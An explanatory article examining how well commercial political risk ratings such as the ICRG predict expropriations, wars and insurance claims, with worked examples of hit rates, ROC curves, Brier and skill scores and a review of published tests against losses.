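# How well do commercial political risk ratings predict events?

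## What is a political risk rating, and what does it claim to say about the future?

Political risk is the chance that government action, political conflict or weak institutions will harm an investment or business in a country. For example, a government may seize a mine, cancel a licence or stop a foreign company from taking its profits home, or a civil war may wreck a factory. Country risk is broader and also includes economic and financial dangers, such as a government's default on its debts or the collapse of a currency. A political risk rating is a score or grade for a country that a firm sells or publishes at regular intervals. It is usually based mostly on analysts' judgments. Researchers have most often studied the International Country Risk Guide (ICRG), a set of monthly scores from the PRS Group, an American company.

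Political risk insurers have to put a price on these dangers. A company pays a premium, and the insurer compensates it if a government expropriates its property (takes it without fair payment) or blocks the conversion or transfer of currency, or if war, terrorism or riots destroy its property. Lenders buy similar cover against a government's failure to pay. Both private insurers and public bodies, such as the World Bank's Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, sell these policies. Cover often runs for several years, so the insurer must judge future risks when it signs. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, S&P Global reported that damage to property from the fighting would trigger claims under political violence policies. Such claims have dates and amounts, so they are among the few hard facts anyone can use to check a rating.

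Insurance is only one use of the ratings. PRS Group writes that its financial clients consult them to manage portfolios, guide commodity and currency trades, and decide whether to buy political risk cover. The June 2026 issue of *INVESTIR*, PRS Group's monthly newsletter, lists among the firm's new clients a large Middle Eastern sovereign wealth fund, a research university in California and a state infrastructure investor in Southeast Asia. PRS also trades on its own work, and the May 2026 issue describes the meetings at which the firm's advisers review scores as the main input for its in-house trading desk.

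Economists have used the ICRG as a consistent record of what institutions were like. Staff of the International Monetary Fund chose it as their measure of institutions for a 2019 working paper, quoted in PRS Group's *Clients testimonials*, because it covered more countries and more years than the alternatives. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, used its old score for protection against expropriation as a measure of secure property rights. An insurer wants to know how likely a claim is, and a score that suits these scholars may be of little help with that.

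### Who makes the ratings

The editors of *International Reports*, a weekly newsletter on international finance, created the ICRG in 1980. In 1992 it moved to the PRS Group, which still publishes it monthly. Christopher McKee, the firm's chief executive and owner, writes in *PRS Geopolitics (Winter 2026)* that the guide now holds 42 years of political risk data and has appeared in more than 1,000 articles and book chapters. PRS also sells an older and quite different product, a series of reports on 100 countries, which its *Country Reports* page still offered in 2026. These reports use the Coplin-O'Leary system, named after the two Syracuse University professors who devised it.

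The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), the research arm of the Economist Group, sells a competing product, the Country Risk Service. According to the reseller Quantec's *Country Risk Service* page, subscribers get an overall rating for each country and an outlook on political stability that covers war, social unrest and political violence. IHS Markit, which S&P Global absorbed in 2022, also had its own analysts score countries. Business Environment Risk Intelligence (BERI), a private firm founded by the American academic F. T. Haner, instead used a panel of outside experts who scored countries against fixed criteria.

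Two finance magazines used polls to rate countries. *Institutional Investor* asked bankers to grade each country's creditworthiness from 0 to 100, in a survey that appears to have ended in the later 2010s. *Euromoney* combined expert opinion, weighted at 70%, with three quantitative measures, weighted at 30%. The newest results on its *Country risk ratings* page date from 2014. Euromoney let each expert raise or lower the weight of a factor between 10% and 30%, so two experts who scored every factor the same could still arrive at different totals. An older version, described on Euromoney's *Country Risk* page, gave political risk a quarter of the total weight and defined it as the risk of non-payment for goods, loans and dividends. This definition reflects a creditor's concerns and doesn't obviously cover other losses, such as a factory burned down by rioters.

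Organisations with money at stake produce ratings too. Export credit agencies, the public bodies that insure or finance a country's exporters, grade the countries their customers sell to. Denmark's agency, EIFO, published a model of political instability in *De mest risikable politiske regimer i 2025* (2025) as an early warning of unrest. Allianz Trade, a trade credit insurer, rates 83 countries in its *Country Risk Atlas 2026* (2026) for the risk that companies there will not pay, using 17 short-term and 18 medium-term indicators. Insurance brokers publish indices and maps for their clients. The broker Willis Towers Watson raised Jordan's political violence score from 51 to 57 in one edition of its *Index trend* and left the country's terrorism score at 44.

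A higher score means more danger in the broker's index but less in the ICRG. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, warns that the rating services consider different factors and that their scores are neither standardised nor comparable.

### Inside the ICRG's political score

The ICRG gives each country a political score out of 100 and financial and economic scores out of 50 each, with more points always meaning less risk. PRS Group's *ICRG Methodology* contains fixed scales for the financial and economic points. Inflation between 4% and 5.9%, for example, always gets 8.5 points out of 10. The political score has no such scale. ICRG editors assign points to its twelve components by working through a set list of questions, and the firm describes the result as "subjective analysis of the available information".

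| Component | Maximum points | What the editors judge |
|---|---|---|
| Government stability | 12 | Government unity, legislative strength, popular support |
| Socioeconomic conditions | 12 | Unemployment, consumer confidence, poverty |
| Investment profile | 12 | Contract viability and expropriation, repatriation of profits, payment delays |
| Internal conflict | 12 | Civil war and coup threat, terrorism and political violence, civil disorder |
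| External conflict | 12 | War, cross-border conflict, foreign pressures |
| Corruption | 6 | Patronage, nepotism, secret party funding, bribes |
| Military in politics | 6 | The army's part in government, or its threat to take over |
| Religious tensions | 6 | Domination by one religious group, suppression of religious freedom |
| Law and order | 6 | Strength and impartiality of the courts; public observance of the law |
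| Ethnic tensions | 6 | Hostility between racial, national or language groups |
| Democratic accountability | 6 | Type of government, from alternating democracy (most points) to autarchy (fewest) |
| Bureaucracy quality | 4 | Whether the civil service can carry on when governments change |

A country with a total of 80 or more is in the "Very Low Risk" band, and one with a total under 50 is in the "Very High Risk" band, with three ten-point bands in between. PRS then adds the three scores and halves the sum to get a composite out of 100, in which the political score has half the weight.

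The weights limit how much any one risk can lower a country's score, which a buyer could easily miss. Each of the five large components has three parts worth four points apiece. Expropriation, the classic insured loss, shares one of those parts with the broader risk that contracts won't hold, so a country whose government began to seize foreign property could lose at most four points out of 100 on that line. The threat of a coup shares its four points with civil war. Because PRS adds the components together, strength in one also offsets weakness in another, as the firm itself points out. A country in the middle of a civil war gets the lowest mark for internal conflict, yet with full marks everywhere else it would score 88 and count as very low risk. No real country has that profile, but the same offsetting happens in milder cases. Sovereign Risk Insurance's *Global Political Risk Map 2025*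 (2025), produced with the consultancy Pangea-Risk, instead bases each country's rating on the highest-scoring of ten perils.

McKee has a board of outside practitioners who review the rating changes every month, and the firm now uses AI tools to help with the scores, but the ratings still depend on judgment. In the July 2026 issue of *INVESTIR*, PRS Group distinguishes itself from rivals that rely on "subjective, human-driven narrative reports", but its own political points also begin as an editor's opinion. The fixed questions and long archive make those opinions more consistent, which is a real advantage, but they don't make them objective.

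Iran responded to the attack of 28 February 2026 by firing missiles at American bases in several Gulf states, including Qatar. In the April issue of PRS Group's *INVESTIR* (2026), Qatar has the month's largest fall in political score, at 8.5 points. War and cross-border conflict, the two parts of the external conflict component that deal most directly with fighting, are worth eight points together, so they can't account for the whole drop. PRS names external conflict and government stability as the components under pressure across the Gulf. A fall of 8.5 points is nearly the width of a risk band, and would take a country from 78, rated "Low Risk", to 69.5, rated "Moderate Risk".

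The composite counts political points at half value, so if Qatar's financial and economic scores stood still, the fall in its political score took 4.25 points off the composite. PRS put the composite's decline over the whole year at 4.5 points, so a single month would account for nearly all of it. The following issues of the newsletter are harder to reconcile. PRS gave the twelve-month fall as 12.0 points in May and 9.5 in July, but in June Qatar was missing from the list of the three largest falls, the smallest of which was 4.5. A reader of the newsletter alone cannot tell whether the score briefly recovered or the list was wrong.

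### Present conditions, rankings and dated probabilities

A political risk score of 55 may mean that conditions in a country are bad now, that the country is riskier than a neighbour scoring 70, or that an event such as a coup has a stated chance of happening by a stated date. People switch between these meanings without noticing, and each needs a different test.

Much of the ICRG describes the present. Its lowest mark for internal conflict goes to a country already in a civil war, and its economic points come from annual growth, inflation and budget figures. PRS Group wrote in *Why Do ICRG’s Political Risk Metrics for OPEC Countries Contribute to Roughly* (2026) that it had moved Iran and its neighbours from "low-level friction" to "all-out war" in late February 2026. Such a change can be accurate and useful without being a forecast. A rating of present conditions may still help to predict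 events, since countries with weak courts and restless armies tend to keep them for years, but this has to be checked against the record.

Publishers most readily claim that their ratings rank countries. PRS Group says that its political score exists to assess countries "on a comparable basis", and it announced in *The International Country Risk Guide* that Saudi Arabia had overtaken the United Arab Emirates and Qatar for the best political score in the region. IHS Markit's *Country Risk Ratings* page advises clients to read scores relative to other countries and other risks, because the definitions behind each score are broad. A ranking can be right even if nobody knows how often adverse events occur at any given score. That may be enough for a bank choosing between two markets, but an insurer also needs the frequency to set a premium.

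PRS also publishes worst-case and best-case ICRG scores for one year and five years ahead. Its staff produce them by extending the worst or best trend they see in each component. If a country scores 65, with a one-year worst case of 58 and a best case of 70, and stands at 56 a year later, PRS has not strictly been wrong, because it says the two figures mark a "reasonably possible" outcome and not the extremes. Llewellyn Howell, who wrote the introduction to the methodology, says the two cases give managers a "probabilistic future", but PRS attaches no probabilities to them and does not state how often the actual score should fall between them.

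Ratings in words are ambiguous in the same way. In May 2026 PRS took three points off Mali's political score and called the risk of a new coup "very high", but gave no percentage or time period. One client might read "very high" as a one in ten chance within a year and another as more likely than not, and a year without a coup would be consistent with both readings. Sovereign Risk Insurance specifies a one-year period for its map, but it too gives a grade rather than a probability.

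PRS's other product comes much closer to a forecast. PRS Group's *PRS Methodology* (2014) requires the firm's specialists to name the three governments most likely to hold power in a country after 18 months and after five years, and to give each a percentage. They then judge how political turmoil and various restrictions on business would change under each government. Suppose turmoil is now moderate, which scores 1 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the three governments have probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%. The specialists expect no change under the most likely government (0), slightly more turmoil under the second (+0.5) and much more under the third (+2). Multiplying each change by its probability gives 0 + 0.125 + 0.3 = 0.425, which raises the score from 1 to 1.425. PRS averages the results for several factors and converts the average to a letter. EDI's *Geopolitical Risk Forecasting* (2025),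 a data reseller's catalogue, reproduces the scale, on which A+ means an average below 0.25 and D- means one above 2.75.

The percentages forecast who will govern and have a date, so anyone who kept the old reports could score them. However, PRS always makes the three probabilities add up to 100%, which leaves no chance for a government its specialists did not think of, though political surprises often come from such governments. PRS also counts a change in a government's "orientation" as a new regime, so deciding which forecast came true may take judgment. The letter grades for investment, transfers and exports, which clients see first, have no stated chance of loss.

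The firm claims more in its sales material than in its methodology. EDI calls the ICRG "the world's most predictive" series of its kind. PRS wrote in April 2026 that one part of the external conflict score had been falling for three months before the first strikes on Iran. PRS Group's *The ICRG Shift* (2026) reports a five-point drop in the investment profile of the United States and says that, in the ICRG methodology, such a drop typically leads market moves by three to six months. This rule can be checked because it specifies a signal and a delay, but the published *ICRG Methodology* does not contain it.

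## How can a rating be checked against events?

A score of 62 out of 100 on the ICRG's political scale falls in PRS Group's "Moderate Risk" band. Neither a coup nor a quiet year would prove whether that score was right.

To test the score, a researcher has to choose which event counts, how soon after the score it must happen, and how low a score must be to count as a warning. If the event is an insurance claim for expropriation or war damage, the period is twelve months and the threshold is 65, then a country that scored 62 and had a claim ten months later is a hit. With the threshold at 60, the same country is a miss, and with a period of six months, the claim doesn't count. PRS does not name any of its bands as a warning, so the researcher has to choose the threshold, and should do so before looking at the outcomes.

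Academic forecasters often leave the same gaps. *Racing Horses* (Brandt, Freeman and Schrodt 2011) criticizes some leading forecasts of international conflict as "off on time", meaning that the forecasters state neither when an event will occur nor how uncertain they are. A researcher can add a date afterwards, but the forecaster can object that the date was wrong.

### Which events to count

The choice of event can change the result of a test. In *Fragility in the data*, a study for a commission on fragile states, the economist Mueller (2018) argues that a country's risk of failure can't be defined until failure itself is defined. He used three definitions: a fall of more than 5% in GDP per person in one year, a change in a country's score on a standard scale from autocracy to democracy, and the outbreak of a civil war. Countries that had often suffered one kind of failure had not necessarily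 suffered much from the others. An algorithm that chose the best predictors from 20 variables also selected a different set for each kind. A rating that combines everything into one number may therefore predict one outcome well and another badly.

Insurance claims are the closest match to what buyers of political risk ratings fear. *Evaluating Political Risk Forecasting Models* (2014) describes political risk assessment as working backward from losses that foreign investors could have insured. For *Political risk spreads* (2014), Bekaert, Harvey and colleagues read decision letters going back to 1984 from the Overseas Private Investment Corporation (OPIC), then the American government's political risk insurer. For each claim they recorded the date of the event, the company and the size of the award. Claims cover only part of the damage, however, since many companies never buy this insurance.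 OPIC's claims also concern American firms, so they don't include a government's seizure of a Chinese or French mine.

A count of claims is also hard to interpret without the number of policies. Ten claims on 500 policies is a rate of 2%, while two claims on 20 policies is 10%. Arel-Bundock, Peinhardt and Pond (2020), in *Political Risk Insurance*, made this comparison possible by collecting more than 5,000 OPIC contracts and all the claims filed under them, for 162 countries between 1961 and 2017. They built the data set partly because firms' losses abroad often never become public.

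Claims also vary widely in size. OPIC paid $217 million on one claim in 1999, but a simple count gives it the same weight as a small claim for a broken window. When Willis Towers Watson recalibrated its political risk ratings against past claims and losses, some of its ratings for expropriation fell, because expropriations are catastrophic but rare, and some of its ratings for currency inconvertibility rose. A rating can look poor if it emphasizes severity and the test counts events, or if it emphasizes frequency and the test measures losses.

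News stories cover far more countries than claims do. Bekaert and colleagues searched English-language news for stories that named a country and contained terms for events such as contract changes, harm to foreign staff or war. They divided the number of these stories by the number of all stories naming the country, then subtracted the same ratio for the United States. This measure does not depend on anyone's opinion of the country, but a story about a feared coup or the anniversary of an old one may contain the same words as a report of a real one. Raters also read the news, so if alarming coverage leads an analyst to cut a score and then continues for a year, the score will seem to have predicted an event even if none took place.

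Other researchers have checked ratings against financial markets. Oetzel, Bettis and Zenner (2001), in *Country risk measures*, used currency fluctuations as a proxy for overall country risk to examine eleven measures across seventeen countries and nineteen years. Exchange rates are public and precise, but they suit country risk better than political risk. A currency can collapse because oil prices fall, and a government can seize a foreign factory without moving its currency. *Political Risk, Economic Risk and Financial Risk* instead compares the later returns on two portfolios, one of countries whose ratings had worsened and one of countries whose ratings had improved. This tests whether a rating contains information that investors have missed, so an accurate rating could fail if investors already had the same information.

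Regime change is an attractive outcome to test ratings against because it is easy to date. In PRS Group's country reports, an asterisk marks a forecast that the government will be replaced, whether by coup, election or any other means. But an orderly election may cost investors nothing, and even a coup does not always cause a loss. According to PRS's own ICRG methodology, a military regime may bring new stability and reduce business risk in the short term. Someone who tests a rating against coups therefore also needs separate evidence that coups hurt investors.

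### Turning a score into a probability

Once the event and the period are fixed, past records can turn a score into a probability. Suppose a firm scored 140 countries at the start of each of ten past years, giving 1,400 cases. An analyst can group the cases by score and count how many in each group had the event within the following twelve months. If 400 cases scored between 60 and 69.9, and 8 of them had a claim, the frequency is 2%. A country that scores 62 today then gets a 2% chance of a claim in the coming year. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* points out that sports forecasters similarly use statistical methods to convert team ratings into probabilities.

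The main weakness is that the estimate rests on only eight events, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to about 4%. Narrower score ranges would separate a 62 from a 69, but each would contain fewer events and give a less reliable estimate. The method also assumes that analysts score countries today as they did in the past.

The researcher must also estimate the probabilities on earlier years and test them on later ones, since a formula tends to look better on the data used to make it. When Mueller tested his own forecasting model on the years 1989 to 2014, he predicted each year with a version estimated only on data up to the previous year, as a policymaker would have had to do.

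A probability is useful because an investor can calculate with it. If a project is due to pay $100 million next year but has a 10% chance of paying nothing because of a political event, its expected payment is $90 million. Bekaert and colleagues remark that it is "not obvious" how to make the same adjustment from a rating score.

### Hits, false alarms and the Brier score

Suppose a rating covers 140 countries, and 4 of them have a crisis during the year. The 20 countries with the worst scores include 3 of those 4.

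| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 20 scores | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Other countries | 1 | 119 | 120 |
| Total | 4 | 136 | 140 |

The hit rate is the share of crises that came with a warning, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. However, 17 of the 20 warnings, or 85%, were false alarms. The false alarm rate has a different denominator. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006), a study of weather forecasts, defines it as the number of false alarms divided by the number of cases in which no event occurred, here 17 out of 136, or 12.5%. A seller could truthfully advertise 12.5% while a critic quotes 85%, so a reader needs to know which measure is being used.

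The hit rate and the false alarm rate both depend on the threshold, the probability above which a forecast counts as a warning. *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) uses a well-known academic model of civil war to forecast the years 2000 to 2009, when 33 civil wars began. With a threshold of 50%, the model caught 2 of the 33 and raised no false alarms. At 10% it caught 15, with 256 false alarms, and at 5% it caught 21, with 508. A bank that can cheaply review its loans might accept the 5% threshold, but a company that would have to evacuate its staff at every warning could not.

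To compare ratings without picking one threshold, researchers plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen crisis country had a riskier score than a randomly chosen quiet one, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the 140-country example, the area is about 0.81 using only the two groups. Ward and colleagues got 0.65 for the civil war model.

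The area measures discrimination, which is how well the scores rank cases where the event happens above cases where it does not. If the firm in the example had stated 90% for its worst 20 countries and 50% for the rest, the ranking and the area would be the same, but the forecasts would be absurd. Checking whether the probabilities are the right size requires a separate test of calibration. In a well-calibrated forecast, for example, events given a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. The civil war model was poorly calibrated, because its yearly probabilities added up to 81 new wars over the decade and 33 began.

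The Brier score takes both qualities into account. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, p is a stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and Σ means the sum over all the forecasts. A lower score is better. The percentages in PRS's country reports could be used in this formula directly. If PRS gives a government a 60% chance of still being in power in 18 months and it is, that forecast contributes (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the government has lost power, the forecast contributes 0.36.

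In the 140-country example, suppose the firm gives each of the worst 20 countries a 15% chance of a crisis and each of the other 120 a chance of 1 in 120, or about 0.8%. The sum then has four parts:

- The 3 crises in the worst group contribute 3 × 0.85² = 2.1675.
- The 17 false alarms contribute 17 × 0.15² = 0.3825.
- The crisis in the other group contributes (119/120)² = 0.9834.
- The 119 quiet countries there contribute 119 × (1/120)² = 0.0083.

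The total is 3.5417, and dividing by 140 gives a Brier score of 0.0253. More than a quarter of the total comes from the one crisis the firm missed.

A score of 0.0253 looks superb, but almost any forecast of a rare event does. Someone who stated a 0% chance for every country would score 0.0286. A skill score corrects for this by comparing the forecast with a simple baseline:

Skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast ÷ Brier score of the baseline)

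The usual baseline is the base rate, which is 4 in 140 here, or 2.9%. Forecasting a 2.9% chance for all 140 countries gives a Brier score of 0.0278, so the rating's skill is 1 − 0.0253/0.0278, or about 9%. A perfect forecast has a skill of 100%, and a forecast worse than the baseline has a negative skill. The civil war model's Brier score of 0.029 was small but worse than its baseline. There were 33 new wars in roughly 1,300 country-years, a base rate of about 2.5%, and forecasting 2.5% every time would have scored about 0.025.

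CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, an Australian guide to checking weather forecasts, lists random chance and persistence (the assumption that nothing will change) as possible baselines, along with the base rate. Persistence is hard to beat in politics because a country at war this year is very often at war the next.

Even the 9% is too generous, because the probabilities behind it, 15% and 1 in 120, are the exact frequencies in the year being tested. In practice the firm would have to set its probabilities from earlier years, and one crisis more or less among the worst 20 could then decide whether the rating looked useful. If 2 of the next year's 4 crises fell among the worst 20, the same probabilities would have a skill of under 2%, and if only 1 did, the skill would be about minus 6%.

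More years of data make the check more reliable, but slowly. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated that a forecaster who picks the right winner 75% of the time would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone tossing a coin. Counting results from the 50 states separately does not solve the problem, because forecast errors in different states tend to go in the same direction.

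The same difficulty arises with countries, since a regional war or a global financial shock hits many of them at once. Grimmer and colleagues give a formula in which the uncertainty about a forecaster's accuracy (its variance) is proportional to (1 − ρ)/(N × T) + ρ/T, where N is the number of places, T the number of elections and ρ the correlation between errors in different places. Adding places shrinks only the first term. With a modest correlation of 0.1, 140 countries in a single year provide about as much information as nine independent ones. Monthly publication does not multiply the evidence by twelve either, because a country's twelve scores before a coup all relate to the same coup.

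### Three traps

A study that starts with crises and looks back at the ratings can show whether scores were already low or falling, but not how many other countries had equally low or falling scores and no crisis. Bekaert and colleagues used this approach with insurance claims. They took the first claim in each of 20 countries and followed the average ICRG political score over the 48 months before it. In the 140-country example, a researcher who studied only the 4 countries in crisis would find the 3 hits but not the 17 false alarms.

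A milder form of the mistake is to keep every crisis but only a few of the quiet cases. If a researcher matches the 4 crisis countries with 12 quiet ones, crises make up 25% of the sample when their real frequency is under 3%, and without a correction the estimated probabilities will be much too high. King and Zeng (2001), in *Improving Forecasts of State Failure*, concluded that errors of method had inflated the forecast probabilities and exaggerated the claimed accuracy of the State Failure Task Force, a group of academics who advised the Central Intelligence Agency. The corrections were easy to make and had a very large effect.

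A rating can also appear to predict events when it only reflects permanent differences between countries. Hamill and Juras illustrate this with an imaginary planet that has two small islands, one warm and one cold, where nobody can forecast the weather. Each day's forecast is a random draw from the island's usual range of temperatures, so it reflects only the island's climate and should have no skill. But when they pooled 40,000 simulated days from the islands and used a single baseline for both, the forecasts showed skill on the standard measures, and this apparent skill grew as they made the islands' climates more different.

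The same error is easy to make with country ratings, since ranking Afghanistan as riskier than the United Kingdom takes no foresight. If the worst 20 countries in the example were the same every year, a firm that never changed a score would still have a skill of 9% in a year like the one described. Its skill would be zero if the baseline gave those 20 countries their usual 15% chance and the others their usual 1 in 120. Bekaert and colleagues' test with news stories pooled 43 countries from 1987 to 2011, so lasting differences between calm and violent countries could explain part of any match it found.

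Mueller separated the two abilities in a test of the Fragile States Index, an annual ranking by the Fund for Peace, an American non-profit. He drew one ROC curve for the index itself and another that used only each country's changes over time. For sharp economic declines, the curve based on changes was lower at most points, and for civil wars the changes gave the wrong signal. Mueller compares such an index to calling an object fragile because it has already broken. How much this matters depends on the buyer. A company choosing where to build its first foreign factory gains from a correct ranking even if it never changes, but one that already owns a factory in a risky country wants to know when the danger is rising.

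Ratings also differ from weather forecasts because people can act on them and change the outcome. If a low score frightens investors away, the country has fewer foreign factories to seize and may have few insurance claims as a result. Arel-Bundock and colleagues note that investors may stay out of a market when they cannot be sure of their property rights, even if the returns there are high. Bekaert and colleagues estimated the extra interest that lenders charge a government because of political risk, and found that net foreign investment was about 12% higher when this spread was one percentage point lower. Dividing claims by the number of insurance policies corrects for some of this effect, but the firms that still invest in a dangerous country may be the ones best able to protect themselves.

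Governments respond to warnings too. A working paper from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes politics as an adaptive system, in which each side's actions depend on what the others do, and argues that designers of early warning systems must allow for this. In the 140-country example, if a warning leads a government to settle a dispute with its army and so avoid a coup, there are 3 crises that year instead of 4, and 2 of them are in the worst group. The hit rate falls from 75% to 67% and the number of false alarms rises from 17 to 18, so the rating's record gets worse because its warning worked. A downgrade can also improve the record, if it starts the flight of money that brings on the crisis.

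A rating firm could excuse every false alarm by claiming that someone prevented the event, so this claim needs evidence. A researcher can check whether investors withdrew, the government changed course or foreign mediators arrived after the score fell and before the danger passed. If false alarms are just as common in countries where nobody acted, prevention does not explain them.

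## Do badly rated countries suffer more losses later?

Few researchers have compared political risk ratings with what investors later lost. The comparison requires old scores and records of losses, and rating firms and insurers keep most of both private. The published tests suggest that badly rated countries have more trouble in later years, but largely because the same countries are in trouble year after year. There is much less evidence that a falling rating gives useful warning.

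### Losses between 1987 and 1992

Llewellyn Howell, a professor of international management who also wrote the introduction to the ICRG methodology, published the earliest test with Chaddick in 1994. They took 1986 political risk projections from *The Economist*, BERI and Political Risk Services, the PRS Group's line of country reports. They then scored 36 countries from 0 to 10 for the losses American companies suffered there between 1987 and 1992. They based the scores on OPIC's payments for expropriation, inconvertible currency, war damage and civil strife, along with news stories, company reports and interviews.

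Political Risk Services' projections correlated most strongly with the losses, followed by BERI's and then *The Economist*'s. The raters made their projections before the losses happened. The loss score started at 0, so countries with no losses could count against a rater that had marked them as dangerous.

PRS Group says in its *FAQ* that its projections proved "most accurate" when tested against investors' losses. It names no study, but this result is probably the basis for the claim. Coming first among three raters does not show that the projections were accurate. The FAQ also promotes the ICRG alongside the country reports, but Howell and Chaddick tested the firm's Coplin-O'Leary system, not the ICRG, which the firm did not yet own in 1986. Bekaert and colleagues later found that the two systems' scores are highly correlated, so the ICRG might well have done about as well.

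Thirty-six countries is also a small sample for stepwise regression, the method Howell and Chaddick used, in which software picks the variables that best fit the outcome from a list of candidates. If ten variables have nothing to do with losses, and each has a 5% chance of passing the software's test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so a model built this way needs a second test on new data.

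A later researcher repeated the exercise with losses from 1994 to 2004 and got different results, but Bekaert and colleagues point out that this study had only 14 countries. A correlation of 0.5 measured in 14 countries is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.8, and in 36 countries with one from about 0.2 to 0.7, so the two studies could have disagreed by chance. They also covered different periods. Governments seized foreign property much less often in the late 1980s than in the 1960s and 1970s, and seizures became more common again from the mid-1990s, so the 1994 result is weak evidence of how well the ratings predict losses when expropriation is frequent.

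Neither set of losses was adjusted for how much American companies had invested in each country, so a rater could look wrong for giving the same score to a country with heavy investment and one with little.

The PRS Group's best evidence on investors' losses comes from Howell, who by 2014 was the firm's senior advisor emeritus. His writing doesn't read like a sales pitch, though. In *Evaluating Political Risk Forecasting Models* he complains that few of the many rating services concentrate on forecasting, and he names only the PRS reports, BERI and the ICRG as dealing explicitly with the future, "as good as that might be".

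In *Asia at risk*, Howell and Xie (1996) tested *The Economist*'s and BERI's models in the Asian countries that foreign investors had rushed into during the 1990s. They found that a model forecast better when it was based on a theory of why given conditions would lead to losses. They also judged that both models included conditions that clearly pointed to future trouble, and that the models could guide investors "with some revisions", though a revised model would need its own test on later losses.

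### Currencies as a substitute for losses

Oetzel and colleagues reached a much harsher conclusion in 2001. They studied whether country risk measures could predict periods of intense instability, and concluded that commercial measures were "very poor at predicting actual realized risks". They listed eleven widely used measures, including credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, *Institutional Investor*'s poll of bankers, and the ICRG. Some publishers charged too much or restricted access, and the statistical comparison covered only four of the eleven.

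The study used currency movements in place of losses, which can give misleading results when testing political ratings. If a government fixes its exchange rate and forbids foreign companies to convert their profits into dollars, the official rate doesn't move, so the year counts as calm even though insured companies file claims for inconvertibility. Conversely, a fall in the currency counts as a loss, but it can help a foreign company that makes goods for export, because its wages and rents become cheaper in dollars.

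The result still counts against ratings that are presented as covering more than politics. Exchange-rate stability is one of the five measures in the ICRG's financial score, so the composite is supposed to reflect currency trouble. The political score also overlaps with economic conditions. Bekaert and colleagues found a correlation of almost 0.7 between it and a combined economic and financial rating, which means that the two share about half of their variation. With that much overlap, the political score should have had some success in forecasting currencies, unless both ratings mostly describe the present. On the other hand, exchange rates are hard to forecast from public information because currency traders act on it quickly.

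The results for share prices are weaker. *Political Risk, Economic Risk and Financial Risk* compared four ICRG scores and *Institutional Investor*'s credit ratings with later stock returns. The ratings helped predict returns, but the political score helped least. PRS Group quotes praise for the "great predictive value" of ICRG data for equity returns without separating the political score from the financial one.

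*Measures of Political Risk* (2016) suggests that analysts' scores may do badly because they follow recent trends. If a country grows quickly for several years and attracts many foreign investors, people come to see it as safer. Yet its government may be just as likely as before to change policy in a harmful way over the next decade or two. This matters most to investors who can't move what they have built, such as a power station or toll road. The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it, and a test would require records of losses over ten years or more. Yackee (2014), a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, also argues that ready-made indices are of limited use for measuring objective political risk.

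### Twenty countries before their first claim

Bekaert and colleagues also used insurance claims, but their record was much longer than Howell and Chaddick's, starting in 1984, when the ICRG data begin. Their estimates of how political risk affects governments' borrowing costs depended on the ratings having some power to predict events, and beforehand they thought it "far from clear" that the ratings had any.

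The researchers started with the first claim in each of 20 countries, whether or not OPIC had paid it. They subtracted the average for all emerging markets from each score, then averaged the countries' adjusted scores for the 48 months before the event.

The average score was well below that of other emerging markets, and it fell further as the event approached. The decline also appeared over periods of only one, two or three years before the event. The median also fell, so a few collapsing countries did not produce the pattern on their own. The paper calls the evidence "suggestive", which is fair, because several other explanations could have produced the same chart.

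One possibility comes from subtracting the emerging-market average. If a country stays at 55 points while the average rises from 60 to 64, its adjusted score drops from −5 to −9, although no analyst has marked it down. An insurer comparing countries might still find the adjusted score useful, but anyone watching the country's published score would see no warning.

The date of the claim can also make a rating seem to have given more warning than it did. Suppose a civil war begins in 1990 and destroys an American-owned factory in 1993. Analysts who cut the country's score in 1990 because fighting had started would appear to have given three years' warning, although they had only reported the war. The lower score would still have helped the factory's owner, who could also have learned of the war from the news.

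The trend line may also be less certain than it looks. Scores change little from month to month, and series that drift slowly often show a clear upward or downward trend over four years by chance.

The biggest gap is that nobody counted the false alarms, meaning countries whose scores fell without a later claim. Suppose 20 of 100 emerging markets have a claim, and the adjusted scores of all 20 fell beforehand. The adjusted scores are relative to an average, so roughly half of the other 80 countries might also have falling scores at any time. Then 60 countries would have falling scores and 20 of them would have claims, a rate of 33%, compared with 20% for all countries. If only 10 of the other 80 had falling scores, the rate would be 20 out of 30, or 67%. The chart would look the same in both cases, but an insurer would want to charge quite different premiums.

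The authors compare political risk ratings to the grades that Moody's and Standard & Poor's give to bonds. These grades don't show which bond will default, but junk bonds as a group default much more often than highly rated ones. Likewise, political ratings could be right on average and still miss particular events, such as the Arab uprisings of 2011, which the authors agree came largely as a surprise. The comparison is sensible, but people trust bond grades because the agencies count both the bonds in each grade that defaulted and those that didn't, and the claims study has no such count.

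### The 44-month warning

In 2026 the PRS Group made the much stronger claim that ICRG ratings typically begin to deteriorate 44 months before an investor files a political risk insurance claim, which it said gives portfolio managers time to hedge. It published the figure in *The Cost of Risk*, a page promoting the ICRG, as one of five "definitive studies", but didn't identify who carried out the study.

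The closest published match is the claims study by Bekaert and colleagues, which does not support or report the 44-month figure. Their tests cover 48 months because they chose a four-year window. They measured from the date of the political event and recorded the date of the investor's notice separately. A company may file its claim some time after the event, so counting back from the filing would make the warning look longer. Even a figure of 44 months read off their chart would be an average of 20 countries. Individual countries' ratings could have started falling five years or one month before the event.

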